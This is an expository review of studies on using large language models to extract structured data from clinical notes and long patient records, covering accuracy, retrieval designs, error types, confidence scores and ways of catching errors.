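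*EarlyDx* (2026) found a similar gap in a harder task, listing the diagnoses for an emergency visit. General models without extra training recovered 37% to 65% of the diagnoses named in the input, but only 9% to 31% of those not named there. A clinician recovered 45% of the named diagnoses and 48% of the others.

Questions with more options also produce lower scores, but some of that drop is arithmetic. Chen, Maddali and colleagues asked two models to choose among seven categories of lung disease. Accuracy was 91.1% for gpt-oss-120b and 88.0% for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 97.5% and 97.0% on the yes-or-no questions. Suppose a researcher rewrites each choice among seven categories as seven yes-or-no answers. A wrong choice then gives two wrong answers, one for the category the model chose and one for the category it should have chosen, and five correct ones. An accuracy of 91.1% becomes:

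1 − 0.089 × 2/7 = 97.5%

The same calculation converts 88.0% to 96.6%. The ten actual questions also covered treatment and progression, so the close match is partly luck. The researchers also had not refined the seven-category prompt separately. Still, the lower figures are weak evidence that the task was harder for the models.

Models also have trouble distinguishing findings the doctor ruled out from findings the note doesn't mention. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had two sizes of GPT-5.4 fill in 17 fields with "yes", "no" or "not documented", using three differently worded prompts. The median kappa between prompts was just under 0.7 for both models. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented", so each model marked mostly the same findings as present under all three prompts. If researchers don't need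 to know whether the doctor explicitly ruled something out, merging the two answers makes the field more reliable.

### How much do model size and prompting matter?

*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 open-weight models on pathology and radiology reports from the Netherlands, Britain and the Czech Republic. The reports formed seven datasets covering six medical topics, one of them in two languages. The table gives the average score for each group of three models, using the best of six prompting methods for each model.

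| Group | Parameters | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Large general models | More than 150 billion | 0.78 |
| Medium general models | 40 to 150 billion | 0.77 |
| Small general models | 4 to 40 billion | 0.77 |
| Specialised medical models | 27 to 70 billion | 0.73 |
| Tiny general models | Up to 4 billion | 0.57 |

A score of 0.77 is an average over fields that the researchers scored in different ways, so it does not mean that 77% of the answers were right. For fields with fixed options they used balanced accuracy, the mean of the recall for each option, which counts a rare option as much as a common one. Numbers had to match exactly. For free text, software measured how similar the model's answer was in meaning to the correct one. This measure is very lenient. It gives "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" a similarity of 0.96, and "Bladder" and "Head-and-neck" 0.77. The scores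 are useful for comparing models on the same fields, but not for estimating how many errors a database would contain.

On this evidence, accuracy improves a lot with model size up to several billion parameters and little after that. The pattern was similar within one model family in Fink and colleagues' labelling study of CT reports on blood clots in the lungs. Qwen3 had an F1 of 0.86 with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.93 with 4 billion, 0.96 with 8 billion and 0.97 with 32 billion.

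In the NIH study, larger models did better mainly because they produced fewer false positives. Llama 3's precision rose from 35% with 8 billion parameters to 75% with 70 billion, while its recall fell from 84% to 67%. Size made less difference in the later Qwen 2.5 family, where F1 was 66.4% with 7 billion parameters and 67.9% with 72 billion.

The medical models' lower score doesn't show that medical training is harmful. Two of the three were built on Llama 3, which is older than most of the general models in the comparison. A fairer test would compare each medical model with the general model it was built on.

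A newer model can also do worse than its predecessor on an existing prompt. At Stanford, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 92.0% accurate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 95.5%. The researchers had refined their prompts on GPT-4o and told every model to answer only "yes" or "no". They had also switched off Claude 3.7's extended thinking, so it could not write out any reasoning before answering. In Basel, four of the five models did better when they could reason in free text before filling in the fields. It therefore makes sense to retest a prompt when changing models.

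#### What a better prompt can gain

Spaanderman and colleagues tested two prompting methods against a plain instruction. Few-shot prompting, with three worked examples, improved scores by 5.1%. What they call a prompt graph improved them by 12.7%. It splits the task into smaller questions, and the answer to one can determine what the model is asked next. The paper's summary reports a 13% improvement for both methods, which matches the detailed results only for the prompt graph.

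Even the 12.7% is probably too high, because it appears to be the average gain in only the 37 of 105 combinations of model and dataset where the prompt graph was the best method. A team that has to choose a method in advance would probably gain less. The benefit also depended heavily on the task. The choice of method accounted for 31% of the variation in scores on liver tumours and 35% on brain scans, but less than 2% on each of the other five datasets. The prompt graph took 37.6 seconds per report, compared with 4.5 for few-shot prompting.

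Clear definitions seem to matter more than the prompting method. Simple questions gave poor results at Stanford, so the researchers added rules after examining the mistakes on ten development notes. Under one rule, a visit to the emergency room did not count as a hospital admission. Another gave priority to the "assessment and plan" when parts of a note conflicted. For the liver tumour reports, Spaanderman and colleagues revised the prompts and the reference annotations in turn, using each to find gaps in the other. This is a good way to define a field, but it probably contributed to the score of 0.95 on that dataset. New reports, annotated after the definitions were final, would give a fairer estimate of accuracy.

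When the definitions stay the same, rewording them has a smaller effect. Murin's three prompts all described the same 47 possible reasons for admission. Rewording the prompt changed the model's choice of main reason on about one note in eight, while switching between the two sizes of GPT-5.4 changed it on nearly half. Murin measured only agreement, so these figures don't show which answers were correct. Hier and colleagues also found little effect from shorter rules or definitions, but they tested only ten notes, too few to rule out a meaningful difference.

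### When rules or a small model are enough

Rules work well if the report follows a template and the software can detect entries that don't fit. In the study by Fink and colleagues, radiologists chose from set options but could edit the finished text. The rule-based program flagged any entry that didn't exactly match an option, and 86% of the reports had no flagged entries.

| Method | F1 | Time for all 2,923 reports |
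|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.81 | Almost none |
| Radiologists | 0.92 | 32 hours |
| LLM alone (median of 22 models) | 0.95 | 6.7 hours |
| Rules first, LLM for flagged entries (median) | 0.99 | 1.0 hour |

The hybrid scored highest, but its rules had also produced most of the reference answers. Its speed is a stronger reason to use it, and so is the fact that anyone can check exactly why a rule accepted an entry. In its most common remaining mistake, the LLM chose a value for an entry that the radiologists had judged impossible to resolve, so a prompt for this job should allow "cannot determine" as an answer.

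Small LLMs can also be accurate. Falcon3, with 10 billion parameters, matched GPT-4.1 mini on these reports. In *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis*, the small model Phi-4 read colonoscopy and tissue reports. It was 99.5% accurate on the type of specimen and 98.1% on the diagnosis, but only 90.3% on polyps that the doctor had not removed. Fine-tuning can help a small model further. In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B got every field right in an average of 90% of reports across four report types, and was non-inferior to a second human annotator on all four.

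These successes mostly involve one type of report and facts stated in the report. A team starting a similar project can reasonably try a model of roughly 8 to 30 billion parameters first and compare it with a larger one on the same annotated notes. If the larger model is better on only one or two fields, the team can use it for just those fields.

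## What happens when the answer is spread across a whole record?

LLMs can find plainly stated facts in a patient's whole record, but they are clearly worse at reconstructing a sequence of treatments or choosing between conflicting entries. The answer to a question about one report is usually on a page or two, whereas a question about a patient may require hundreds of documents that repeat one another, give conflicting dates and describe facts that later changed.

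Charts can be very long, and much of their text is not new. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (Myers, Dligach and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that nearly one in five emergency patients has a chart of more than 200,000 words. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of 23,630 hospital progress notes, which found that note writers had typed only 18% of the text and copied 46%, while templates supplied the other 36%.

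Copying text from earlier notes can make an old fact look recent. Suppose the patient in the invented note stopped metoprolol in June, and in August a clinician pasted February's drug list into a new note. The latest note lists a drug the patient no longer takes, so relying on the latest note gives the wrong answer. Counting mentions would also fail if clinicians had pasted the same list ten times.

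Documents can also give different times for one event. An ambulance crew, a triage nurse and a ward nurse may each record when a patient arrived, and all three times may be right for their own purposes. The extractor has to return the time that the database is meant to store.

Sometimes the record doesn't contain the answer. Myers and colleagues tried to reconstruct antibiotic treatment from hospital notes, but in 22.4% of the cases they analysed, the notes lacked the information needed to identify the correct drug and exact dates. The most common reason was that the patient had started treatment at another hospital.

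### Retrieving passages or reading everything

One of the two main ways to give an LLM a long record is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software cuts every note into short passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and does the same for a search query such as "What antibiotics is the patient taking?" The software ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the query's, often alongside a keyword search. It then puts the top few dozen in the prompt, and the LLM answers from those passages alone.

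In the long-context design, software joins all the notes in date order and sends them to the model with the question, without searching them first. The combined text can't exceed the model's context window, the most text it can take at once.

Retrieval fails when the search misses a passage that matters. When it retrieved 20 passages per patient, Myers and colleagues' system missed useful information for 32% of the antibiotics. Retrieval also separates passages from the surrounding text, which makes it harder to tell what came first. The long-context design fails if the record doesn't fit in the model's context window. Even if it does, models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long input.

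Irrelevant notes can also make a model's answers less accurate. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B on questions that drew on several discharge summaries. Another LLM graded the answers, which scored 76 for correctness when the model received only the relevant summaries and 68 when it received all of the patient's notes.

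Myers and colleagues compared the designs on 200 real hospital stays for each task. The table shows results for o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The last column shows how much the model's dates for each antibiotic overlap with the specialist's, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Text given to the model | Scans, with date (F1) | Antibiotic names (F1) | Antibiotic dates (overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
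| Latest notes, up to 8,000 tokens | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 60 retrieved passages, about 8,000 tokens | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Latest notes, up to 64,000 tokens | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Latest notes, up to 128,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Retrieval performed nearly as well as the longest input while using a fraction of the text. All three models in the study did best at naming the antibiotics with retrieval, and best at dating them with one of the two longer inputs. This makes sense because a model can identify a drug from one passage, but the drug's start and end dates may be in notes written weeks apart.

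AlMannaa and colleagues report a similar pattern, though on few questions. On 41 questions about changes over time, using the whole record produced the better answer 22 times and retrieval 15 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On questions about matters such as discharge instructions or mental state, retrieval produced the better answer 29 times and the whole record 13 times.

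Sending the model only the latest notes takes the least compute, but it is risky when the answer depends on something that happened long ago. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on synthetic conversations based on hospital records. Qwen3-8B was 84% accurate when the evidence came from the last few admissions and 36% accurate when it was at least 21 admissions back.

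In the same study, three of the four models averaged 57% accuracy on answerable questions when given the whole history, and 62% when given a mix of retrieved passages and previously extracted facts. They identified 14% of the questions the history couldn't answer as unanswerable with the whole history, and 25% with the mix. These averages leave out the fourth model, Mistral-7B, which returned a valid answer to only 179 of 1,000 questions when given the whole history. All four models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

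### Searching more than once

An LLM can also run several searches and decide after each whether it has enough evidence. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system at the Technical University of Munich's hospital, using the records of 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer that doctors often treat for many years. Two oncologists answered each question independently, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements.

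The agentic system plans its searches, looks up reports and laboratory values by type and date, and searches again if something is missing. It also has written instructions for each type of question. All four designs in the table used the same model, gpt-oss-120b. The hardest questions required applying clinical criteria to several documents from different dates.

| Design | All 469 questions | 90 hardest questions | 89 questions on US records |
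|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 71.5% | 48.9% | 79.2% |
| Repeated search with rewritten queries | 75.4% | 55.4% | 77.9% |
| Whole record | 75.8% | 55.7% | 74.1% |
| Agentic system | 79.6% | 65.1% | 84.9% |

The agentic system's lead was largest for the ten patients with the longest records, where it scored 75.3% and the whole-record design scored 61.8%. Those records are longer than about 245,000 tokens, and gpt-oss-120b accepts about 131,000, so the whole-record design must have left out the oldest documents. Ten patients are too few to measure the gap well.

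Most of the improvement seems to come from the written instructions. Without them, the agentic system's score fell to 76.6%, close to the scores of the simpler designs, while removing any other component lowered it by at most 0.4 points. A team could put similar instructions in an ordinary prompt, but the study doesn't show how much that would help. On the US records, the agentic system came first again but the order of the other three designs reversed, although Moll and colleagues say the ranking held. The study therefore doesn't settle whether retrieval or using the whole record is better.

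The agentic system's errors on simple lookups came mostly from searches that missed the right document. When it got the hardest questions wrong, it had usually found the evidence but combined it incorrectly.

### Retrieval first, the whole record if needed

Tempus AI, a company that sequences tumours and sells clinical data, combined the two main designs to save money. *Evaluation of Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Clinical Abstraction of Electronic Health Records* (Manghnani, Mo and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Tempus employees, reports a test of the system on 222 patients with advanced lung cancer, whose records averaged 248 pages.

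For each field, the software first gave GPT-4o the 16 most relevant 512-character snippets, only a few pages of text. If GPT-4o indicated that these weren't enough, the software sent the entire record to Gemini 1.5 Pro. This saves money on easy fields, but it depends on GPT-4o flagging incomplete snippets, and it might not flag one that contains an outdated cancer stage because the answer looks complete.

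Two abstractors also filled in the fields, and Manghnani and colleagues used Gwet's coefficient to measure agreement. This coefficient is similar to kappa but more stable when one answer is very common. Agreement between the system and each abstractor was 0.92 to 0.98 for diagnosis fields and 0.81 to 0.86 for the first treatment and its start date.

These figures cover only cases in which both the system and the abstractor gave a value, so a missed value doesn't lower them. Where both abstractors had found a value, the system gave one 90.3% of the time, though not always the same one. It also filled in 38.5% of the biomarker fields that both abstractors had left blank, mainly because it often included Tempus's own results when only those from outside laboratories counted. Tempus's results were in the record, so a clearer instruction might prevent many of these errors.

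### Reconstructing years of cancer treatment

Dickerson, McClure and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records*, using 100 patients chosen from a group with complicated breast cancer. The study was led by Stanford and funded by the Stanford Center for Digital Health. The median chart had about 3,100 pages, or 2.3 million tokens. That is more than twice the one-million-token window of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models they tested, so most patients' records were too long to send all at once.

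Their pipeline searches only the document types relevant to each field. For the date of diagnosis, it searches pathology reports first, then clinical notes. It finds passages by exact word match, keyword ranking and similarity of meaning, then sends them to an LLM with a prompt written for that field.

The best model agreed with an oncologist for 99% of patients on whether the cancer had returned, and for 99% on hormone receptor status, which pathology reports state directly. It agreed for 91% on clinical stage, which often requires combining several documents.

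Treatment history was the hardest part. A line of therapy is a set of drugs given together until the doctor changes the plan, and these patients had received a median of seven lines. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity to the first oncologist's answers. Jaccard similarity is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them.

| Source | Cancer drugs | Exact lines of therapy |
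|---|---|---|
| Second oncologist | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Best LLM | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Second-best LLM | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Research coordinators | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The best model's average similarity of 0.77 is roughly what one wrong line per patient would produce. If the oncologist and the model each list seven lines but differ by one drug in one of them, they share six of eight distinct lines, a similarity of 0.75. That much error may be acceptable for counting how many patients ever received a drug, but not for studying what doctors prescribe after a particular treatment fails.

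Agreement between the two best models was about as high as agreement between the two oncologists. This is weak evidence that the models' answers were correct, because both models received the same passages, so both lacked any passage the search missed.

The comparison with research coordinators is also less decisive than it looks. They did their work in 2022, before this study. When the researchers treated all drugs in two common classes as equivalent, the coordinators' score for lines rose from 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.71 for the worst LLM.

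The oncologists were told to ignore notes available only through a viewer for outside hospitals' records, so the main scores don't penalise the pipeline for lacking them. In a second group of 97 patients, the models got one recurrence wrong because only another hospital's notes recorded it.

### Does removing copied text help?

If half of a chart is repetition, deleting the repetition should mean that processing the chart takes less computation. Cahoon and colleagues at Stanford built a program called TRACE to delete it. Stanford's AI institute, Accenture and the Weill Cancer Hub West, a cancer research initiative, supported the work.

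TRACE relies on logs from Epic, the most widely used hospital record system in the United States. The logs show which templates a clinician used in a note and which earlier notes they copied from, but not which words came from each source. TRACE compares the note with those sources and marks matching stretches of at least 50 characters. It deletes template text and keeps only the first instance of copied text. To find reused text that the logs miss, a second step looks for sentences and paragraphs that recur within one patient's notes or appear in the notes of more than five patients.

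In the charts of 1,000 randomly chosen patients, TRACE removed 47.3% of the text, an average of about 220,000 tokens per patient. At $10 per million tokens, that saves about $2.20 each time a model reads the whole chart.

Shortening the notes with TRACE barely changed extraction accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for 13 other illnesses in the notes of 276 liver transplant patients and for seven facts about 100 births. With the shortened notes, its average F1 rose by 0.004 for the transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for the births. But TRACE had removed only 24% of the text in the transplant group and 31% in the birth group, so the test doesn't show that removing nearly half would affect accuracy as little.

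The transplant fields also mostly concern whether a patient has a condition, which one mention can establish. TRACE could be less accurate on a field such as "date the patient last took metoprolol", because it keeps the first copy of a drug list and deletes later ones. Some of those later copies are outdated, but others are the only sign that a clinician confirmed the drug was continuing. Anyone using TRACE for such fields would need to test them separately.

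### A cardiac registry, question by question

Matheson, Castillo and colleagues tested a much wider range of fields in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (August 2026). They reported how well Claude models filled in a US registry of heart catheterisations and procedures to open blocked arteries. The main test had 232 questions and 25 patients, and it produced 4,214 answers because not every question applied to every patient.

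Two certified abstractors answered each question independently, agreed about 98% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The model matched their consensus exactly on 87% of the answers and partly on 2%. It got 9% wrong and declined to answer 1%.

Before the test, the abstractors sorted the questions by how much judgement each required. The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers.

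| Type of question | Questions | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Medication or event flag (was this drug given, did this complication occur?) | 62 | 96.1% |
| Presence of a condition | 41 | 94.9% |
| Administrative details | 18 | 93.7% |
| Laboratory values and measurements | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% |
| Event timing | 4 | 62.0% |

The model did worst at identifying why the patient had come to the catheterisation laboratory, with 3 of 25 answers right (12%). To answer this question, the abstractor considers symptoms, heart tracings, blood tests and the clinical story, then chooses from a list of codes. The model's next-lowest score was 20%, for the date and time of arrival. The study mentions no allowance for small differences, so a time a few minutes off probably counted as wrong.

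Some questions were hard even though they required little judgement. The model's accuracy was 72% for body weight and 48% for one question about a last name. A chart may contain many weights and many names, and the model has to choose the right one. It was always right about the patient's sex and high blood pressure, which may appear dozens of times in a chart but usually with the same answer.

#### Three overall scores

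Matheson and colleagues give three overall accuracy figures for the same test: 89.6%, 84.0% and 91.5%. The 89.6% pools all the answers, like a micro average, while the 84.0% is the average over all 232 questions, like a macro average. The 91.5% is also an average over questions, but leaves out the 75 with fewer than 20 answers. For the last two figures to be consistent, those 75 questions must have averaged about 68%:

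(232 × 84.0 − 157 × 91.5) / 75 ≈ 68

The rarer questions were therefore much harder for the model, but each had so few answers that its score is very uncertain. The 89.6% is the better figure for a hospital estimating how many entries it would have to correct.

#### How firm is the pattern?

Individual scores are imprecise because there were only 25 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the 12% score runs from about 3% to 31%. The timing category contains only four questions. Without the one on arrival time, the category's average would be 76%, the same as for clinical interpretation. The evidence for a gap between simple facts and questions that need judgement is therefore strong, but the further drop to 62% for timing depends on one question.

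The model also received different documents for different questions. In a pilot with three patients at another hospital, questions about medical history had an average of 89 possible sources each. The abstractors used the pilot to choose a set of documents for each group of questions, so most of the main test doesn't measure how well the model searches a full chart. The model received the entire record only for arrival, discharge and procedure start times. Those are three of the four timing questions, so the low timing scores could partly reflect the extra text.

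Matheson and colleagues argue that the hard questions have correct answers, since the abstractors nearly always agreed. They didn't record agreement for each question, but a rough calculation supports their argument. The abstractors agreed on 98% of answers overall, which leaves about 84 disagreements. Even if all 84 had been on the 26 interpretation and timing questions, the abstractors would have agreed on about 87% of those answers, while the model averaged 74%. The abstractors could still have disagreed often on one or two of these questions.

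Carta Healthcare, which sells registry abstraction, conducted the study and supplied the abstractors. Two of the four authors work for the company and the other two advise it. The study had no outside funding.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 the simpler ones. Neither is among Anthropic's newest models, and Haiku 3.5 dates from 2024, so a current model would probably score higher. The gap in scores between simple and complex questions might have been wider if Haiku had answered them all, because Sonnet is the stronger model.

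## Which errors do models make, and can they be caught?

LLMs miss information or misread the note more often than they invent values, which is rare. The resulting errors look plausible enough to pass a quick check. Software can catch malformed output and many invented values, but comparing several models' answers won't reveal errors they share.

### Types of error

A system could get the invented note about metoprolol wrong in at least eight ways.

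| Type of error | Example of what the database would hold |
|---|---|
| Omission | No entry for atrial fibrillation |
| Invented value | Blood pressure 130/80, although the note gives no reading |
| Wrong negation | Patient has chest pain |
| Wrong person | Patient has breast cancer |
| Wrong time | Atrial fibrillation diagnosed in March 2025, the month the drug started |
| Over-inference from a treatment | Patient has high blood pressure, because metoprolol also treats it |
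| Wrong category | Atrial flutter, a different rhythm disorder |
| Invalid format | "Twice daily" in a column that accepts only numbers |

Software can detect the invalid format without looking at the note, and a simple text search would show that the blood pressure reading isn't in the note. The errors in negation, person, time and diagnosis are all based on words the clinician wrote, so noticing them requires understanding the sentence.

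In a prospective study of head and neck cancer consultations, Koevorden and colleagues measured how often some of these errors occur. An open-source LLM and two physicians extracted 29 categories of information from the records of 60 patients, 1,482 pages in all. Six clinical experts then judged 2,555 extracted values. In a blinded first step, they decided whether the model's value matched the physicians' consensus. They then classified each mismatch as incorrect, incomplete, missing, overcomplete or hallucinated.

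The model's accuracy ranged from 74% for pathology to 90% for patient characteristics. Hallucinations made up only 0.16% of the values, or about four, and the experts rated their impact as low. But they rated 68 other values (2.7%) as high-impact errors, slightly more than one per patient, so checking only for hallucinations would have missed the most serious errors. The count of 68 is rough, because the experts' ratings varied widely and the two physicians disagreed 29% of the time. The "incorrect" type also combines several rows of the table above, so the study can't show whether wrong dates were more common than, say, wrong negation.

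Other studies also found few invented values. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) found in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* that MedGemma gave a value where the reference had none in 13 of 1,063 cases (1.2%). Omissions were a bigger problem. Neither of the two models they tested found any values for the location of Crohn's disease or for family history of cancer, though the reference contained both. In *General-purpose large language models can achieve physician-level accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro invented 2 of 2,250 values from simulated liver disease summaries. In its two most serious errors, it attributed a patient's disease to the wrong cause.

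Some errors come from the instructions. In *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026) asked five LLMs and trained medical staff for the previous immune therapies of 30 patients with multiple sclerosis. The LLMs got 15 to 21 of the 30 answers wrong, and the staff got 20 wrong. A common error was not naming the active substance. After the researchers explicitly stated that requirement and listed the trade names, the models made 6 to 12 errors.

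### Do models signal doubt?

Checking would be much easier if a model declined to answer whenever it was likely to be wrong. In the cardiac registry study, Matheson and colleagues told the model to decline when it was not confident. It declined 0.2% of questions about medications and events and 4.9% of questions about event timing, the type it answered least accurately. Its accuracy on timing was 62%, so it gave roughly seven wrong answers for each question it declined.

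Matheson and colleagues suggest that training is part of the reason models guess instead of declining to answer. If a model gets a point for each correct answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while declining earns none. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested five LLMs on clinical tasks with missing information and found that they often stayed highly confident. Open-weight models were the most overconfident. Proprietary models declined more often but still gave many confident wrong answers.

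#### Confidence scores and calibration

Instead of relying on the model to decline, researchers can calculate a confidence score from the probabilities it assigns to each token. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, used the geometric mean. If a model writes a term in three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60, the score is:

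(0.99 × 0.98 × 0.60)^(1/3) = 0.83

Confidence scores are well calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 90% of answers with a score of 0.90 are correct. Calibration alone doesn't make scores useful for choosing which answers to check, because wrong answers must also tend to have lower scores than right ones. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

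Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. A person then checks the 100 answers with the lowest scores and corrects every error among them.

| How well the score separates errors | Errors among the 100 checked | Errors left | Accuracy after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 10 | 90 | 91% |
| Moderately well | 40 | 60 | 94% |
| Perfectly | 100 | 0 | 100% |

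In selective answering, the software accepts the more certain answers and leaves the rest to people. For the same amount of human work, this method removes anywhere from a tenth of the errors to all of them.

Shrestha and Kim had GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick extract findings and body parts from 100 chest X-ray reports, then used the models' confidence scores to decide which items to leave to people. The models had nearly equal F1 (0.83 and 0.84). Keeping errors among the accepted items to 10% meant rejecting 59.3% of GPT-4.1's items but only 19.6% of Llama's, because Llama's scores better separated correct items from incorrect ones. No confidence threshold kept either model's errors to 5%, or to 10% on findings that the radiologist had described as uncertain.

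The method is supposed to guarantee that errors among accepted items stay within a set limit, but it failed to do so here. In the half of the data held back for testing, 87.6% of the items accepted from GPT-4.1 and 87.0% of those from Llama were correct, below the 90% target. Shrestha and Kim had chosen the lowest threshold that met the limit in the other half, which left no margin for chance differences between the halves. A team using this approach should set a stricter limit than it needs and check the result on new notes.

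Calibration also varied with the type of text. Both models were overconfident on the X-ray reports, though exact matching probably exaggerated this. On official US drug labels, GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident. The main exception was the section on use in children, where it was overconfident and only 74.3% accurate. A confidence threshold that works for one field may therefore not work for another.

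Signals from outside the model can help catch errors. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), which covers general documents, describes a classifier that combines the model's uncertainty with other signals, including document quality and page layout. Compared with average token probability, the classifier reduced errors among accepted answers by 70%, averaged over all thresholds. But a confidence threshold can't reveal that the model missed an illness, because only the answers it gave have scores.

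### Quotes and fixed formats

Asking the model to quote the sentence behind each value makes invented values easier to detect, because ordinary software can check whether the quote appears in the note. A person can also use the quote to verify the value in seconds. In the bowel disease study, the model returned a quote and a note number with every value, and one click opened the full note with the passage highlighted.

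A system can quote a note accurately and still record the wrong value. For example, it could quote "Mother had breast cancer at 52" but record breast cancer as the patient's own diagnosis. Checking quotes also doesn't catch omissions. If the system misses a later note that the patient stopped metoprolol, an accurate quote from a February note would make the outdated entry look well supported.

Fixed output formats almost completely solve the narrower problem of badly structured answers. Poser and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for 30 tables using an ordinary written prompt and counted 113 wrongly named columns. When they stressed that the model must keep to the structure, the number rose to 147. When they used the provider's structured output function, which forces the answer into a set layout, the model made no column errors. Values of the wrong type, such as a badly written date, persisted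 more in older models. Gemini 1.5 Flash still produced 34 after several rounds of improvement, down from 81, while the newer o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Pro produced none.

Output in the correct format can still be wrong. A format check would reject "twice daily" in a numeric column but accept a dose of 250 mg where the note has 25 mg. A fixed list of options can even hide uncertainty, because a model with no "not documented" option has to choose a value that may be wrong.

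### Asking again, or asking another model

Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses each token, and measuring how much the answers vary. One version, semantic entropy, first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "AF" and "atrial fibrillation" count as the same answer. Answers that fall into several groups suggest that the model is guessing.

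Checking whether repeated answers agree catches errors that change from one answer to the next. It misses a misreading that the model repeats every time, which is likely if the note itself is misleading. The score is also coarse, since five answers can produce only a few levels of agreement. In *Beyond Logprobs*, repeated sampling cost five times as much per field and barely improved the choice of which fields to send for human review.

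To test whether different models make different mistakes, Poser and colleagues combined the outputs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and o3-mini on their 30 German outpatient reports, with 18 fields per report. They accepted any value that at least two of the models gave.

| Source | Differences from the reference, out of 540 values |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58 |
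| o3-mini | 52 |
| Consensus of the three | 36 |
| Neurology specialists | 22 |

The consensus of the three models had about 30% fewer differences from the reference than the best single model, but lack of a majority was a weak way to flag the differences that remained. The models failed to reach a majority on only 3 of the 540 values, so a person checking just those three would have missed all 36 values that differed from the reference.

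If the models had made their mistakes independently, at least two would have been wrong on only about 17 values. The actual number was more than twice that, so the models tended to fail on the same questions. For current medication other than immune therapy, the three models made 5, 9 and 11 errors and the consensus made 4, so many of the errors must have been different. For walking aids, they made 5, 6 and 7 and the consensus made 6. One difficulty there was distinguishing reports that say the patient uses no walking aid from reports that don't mention one, and voting can't correct a mistake that all the models make.

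Poser and colleagues later judged that only 8 of the 36 differences were errors in content, an error rate of 1.5%, compared with 2.0% for the specialists. Both rates are probably too low. The researchers allowed dates to be off by a month and accepted answers they could justify from the report. They had also refined the prompt on the same 30 reports, and the specialists had helped to make the reference.

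Models often make the same errors outside medicine too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, so adding models to a vote can make it less accurate if most of them are weaker than the best one.

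#### A second model as reviewer

A second model can also help identify which labels people should check. Alwakeel, Buck and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Clinical Abstraction in Pulmonary Embolism Registries* (2025), using CT reports about blood clots in the lungs, 250 from the MIMIC-IV database and 250 from Duke University's hospitals. Llama 3.3 70B labelled each report, and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4 labelled it separately. The software would accept every label on which they agreed and send the rest to a person.

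| Reports | Reviewer model | Labels left for a person | Reports with at least one such label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Phi-4 | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| MIMIC-IV | Gemma 3 27B | 8.7% | 38.8% |
| Duke | Phi-4 | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Duke | Gemma 3 27B | 7.4% | 42.7% |

When Llama and Phi-4 agreed that a clot was present, they were right at least 95% of the time, and when they agreed that there was none, at least 98%. For other findings, such as strain on the right side of the heart, the minimum was 90% for agreed positives and 95% for agreed negatives. For some findings, up to one in ten accepted positives could therefore be wrong, and no person would see them. Alwakeel and colleagues put the remaining error below 4%, but that figure is the share of labels on which the models disagreed, so it leaves out errors that both models made.

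The reviewer's answer should not automatically replace the first one. Phi-4 was right on 24% of the disputed labels at Duke and wrong on 70%, and the remaining outputs were unreadable. In the MIMIC-IV reports, unreadable output accounted for more than half of the disputes, and rerunning the model might resolve some of those.

### Does the same note give the same answer twice?

A model's answers can change between runs, after a change to the prompt, or when the provider updates the model. These changes may not show up in overall accuracy. Two runs that are each 95% accurate on yes-or-no questions could differ on as many as 10% of the answers if they make different mistakes.

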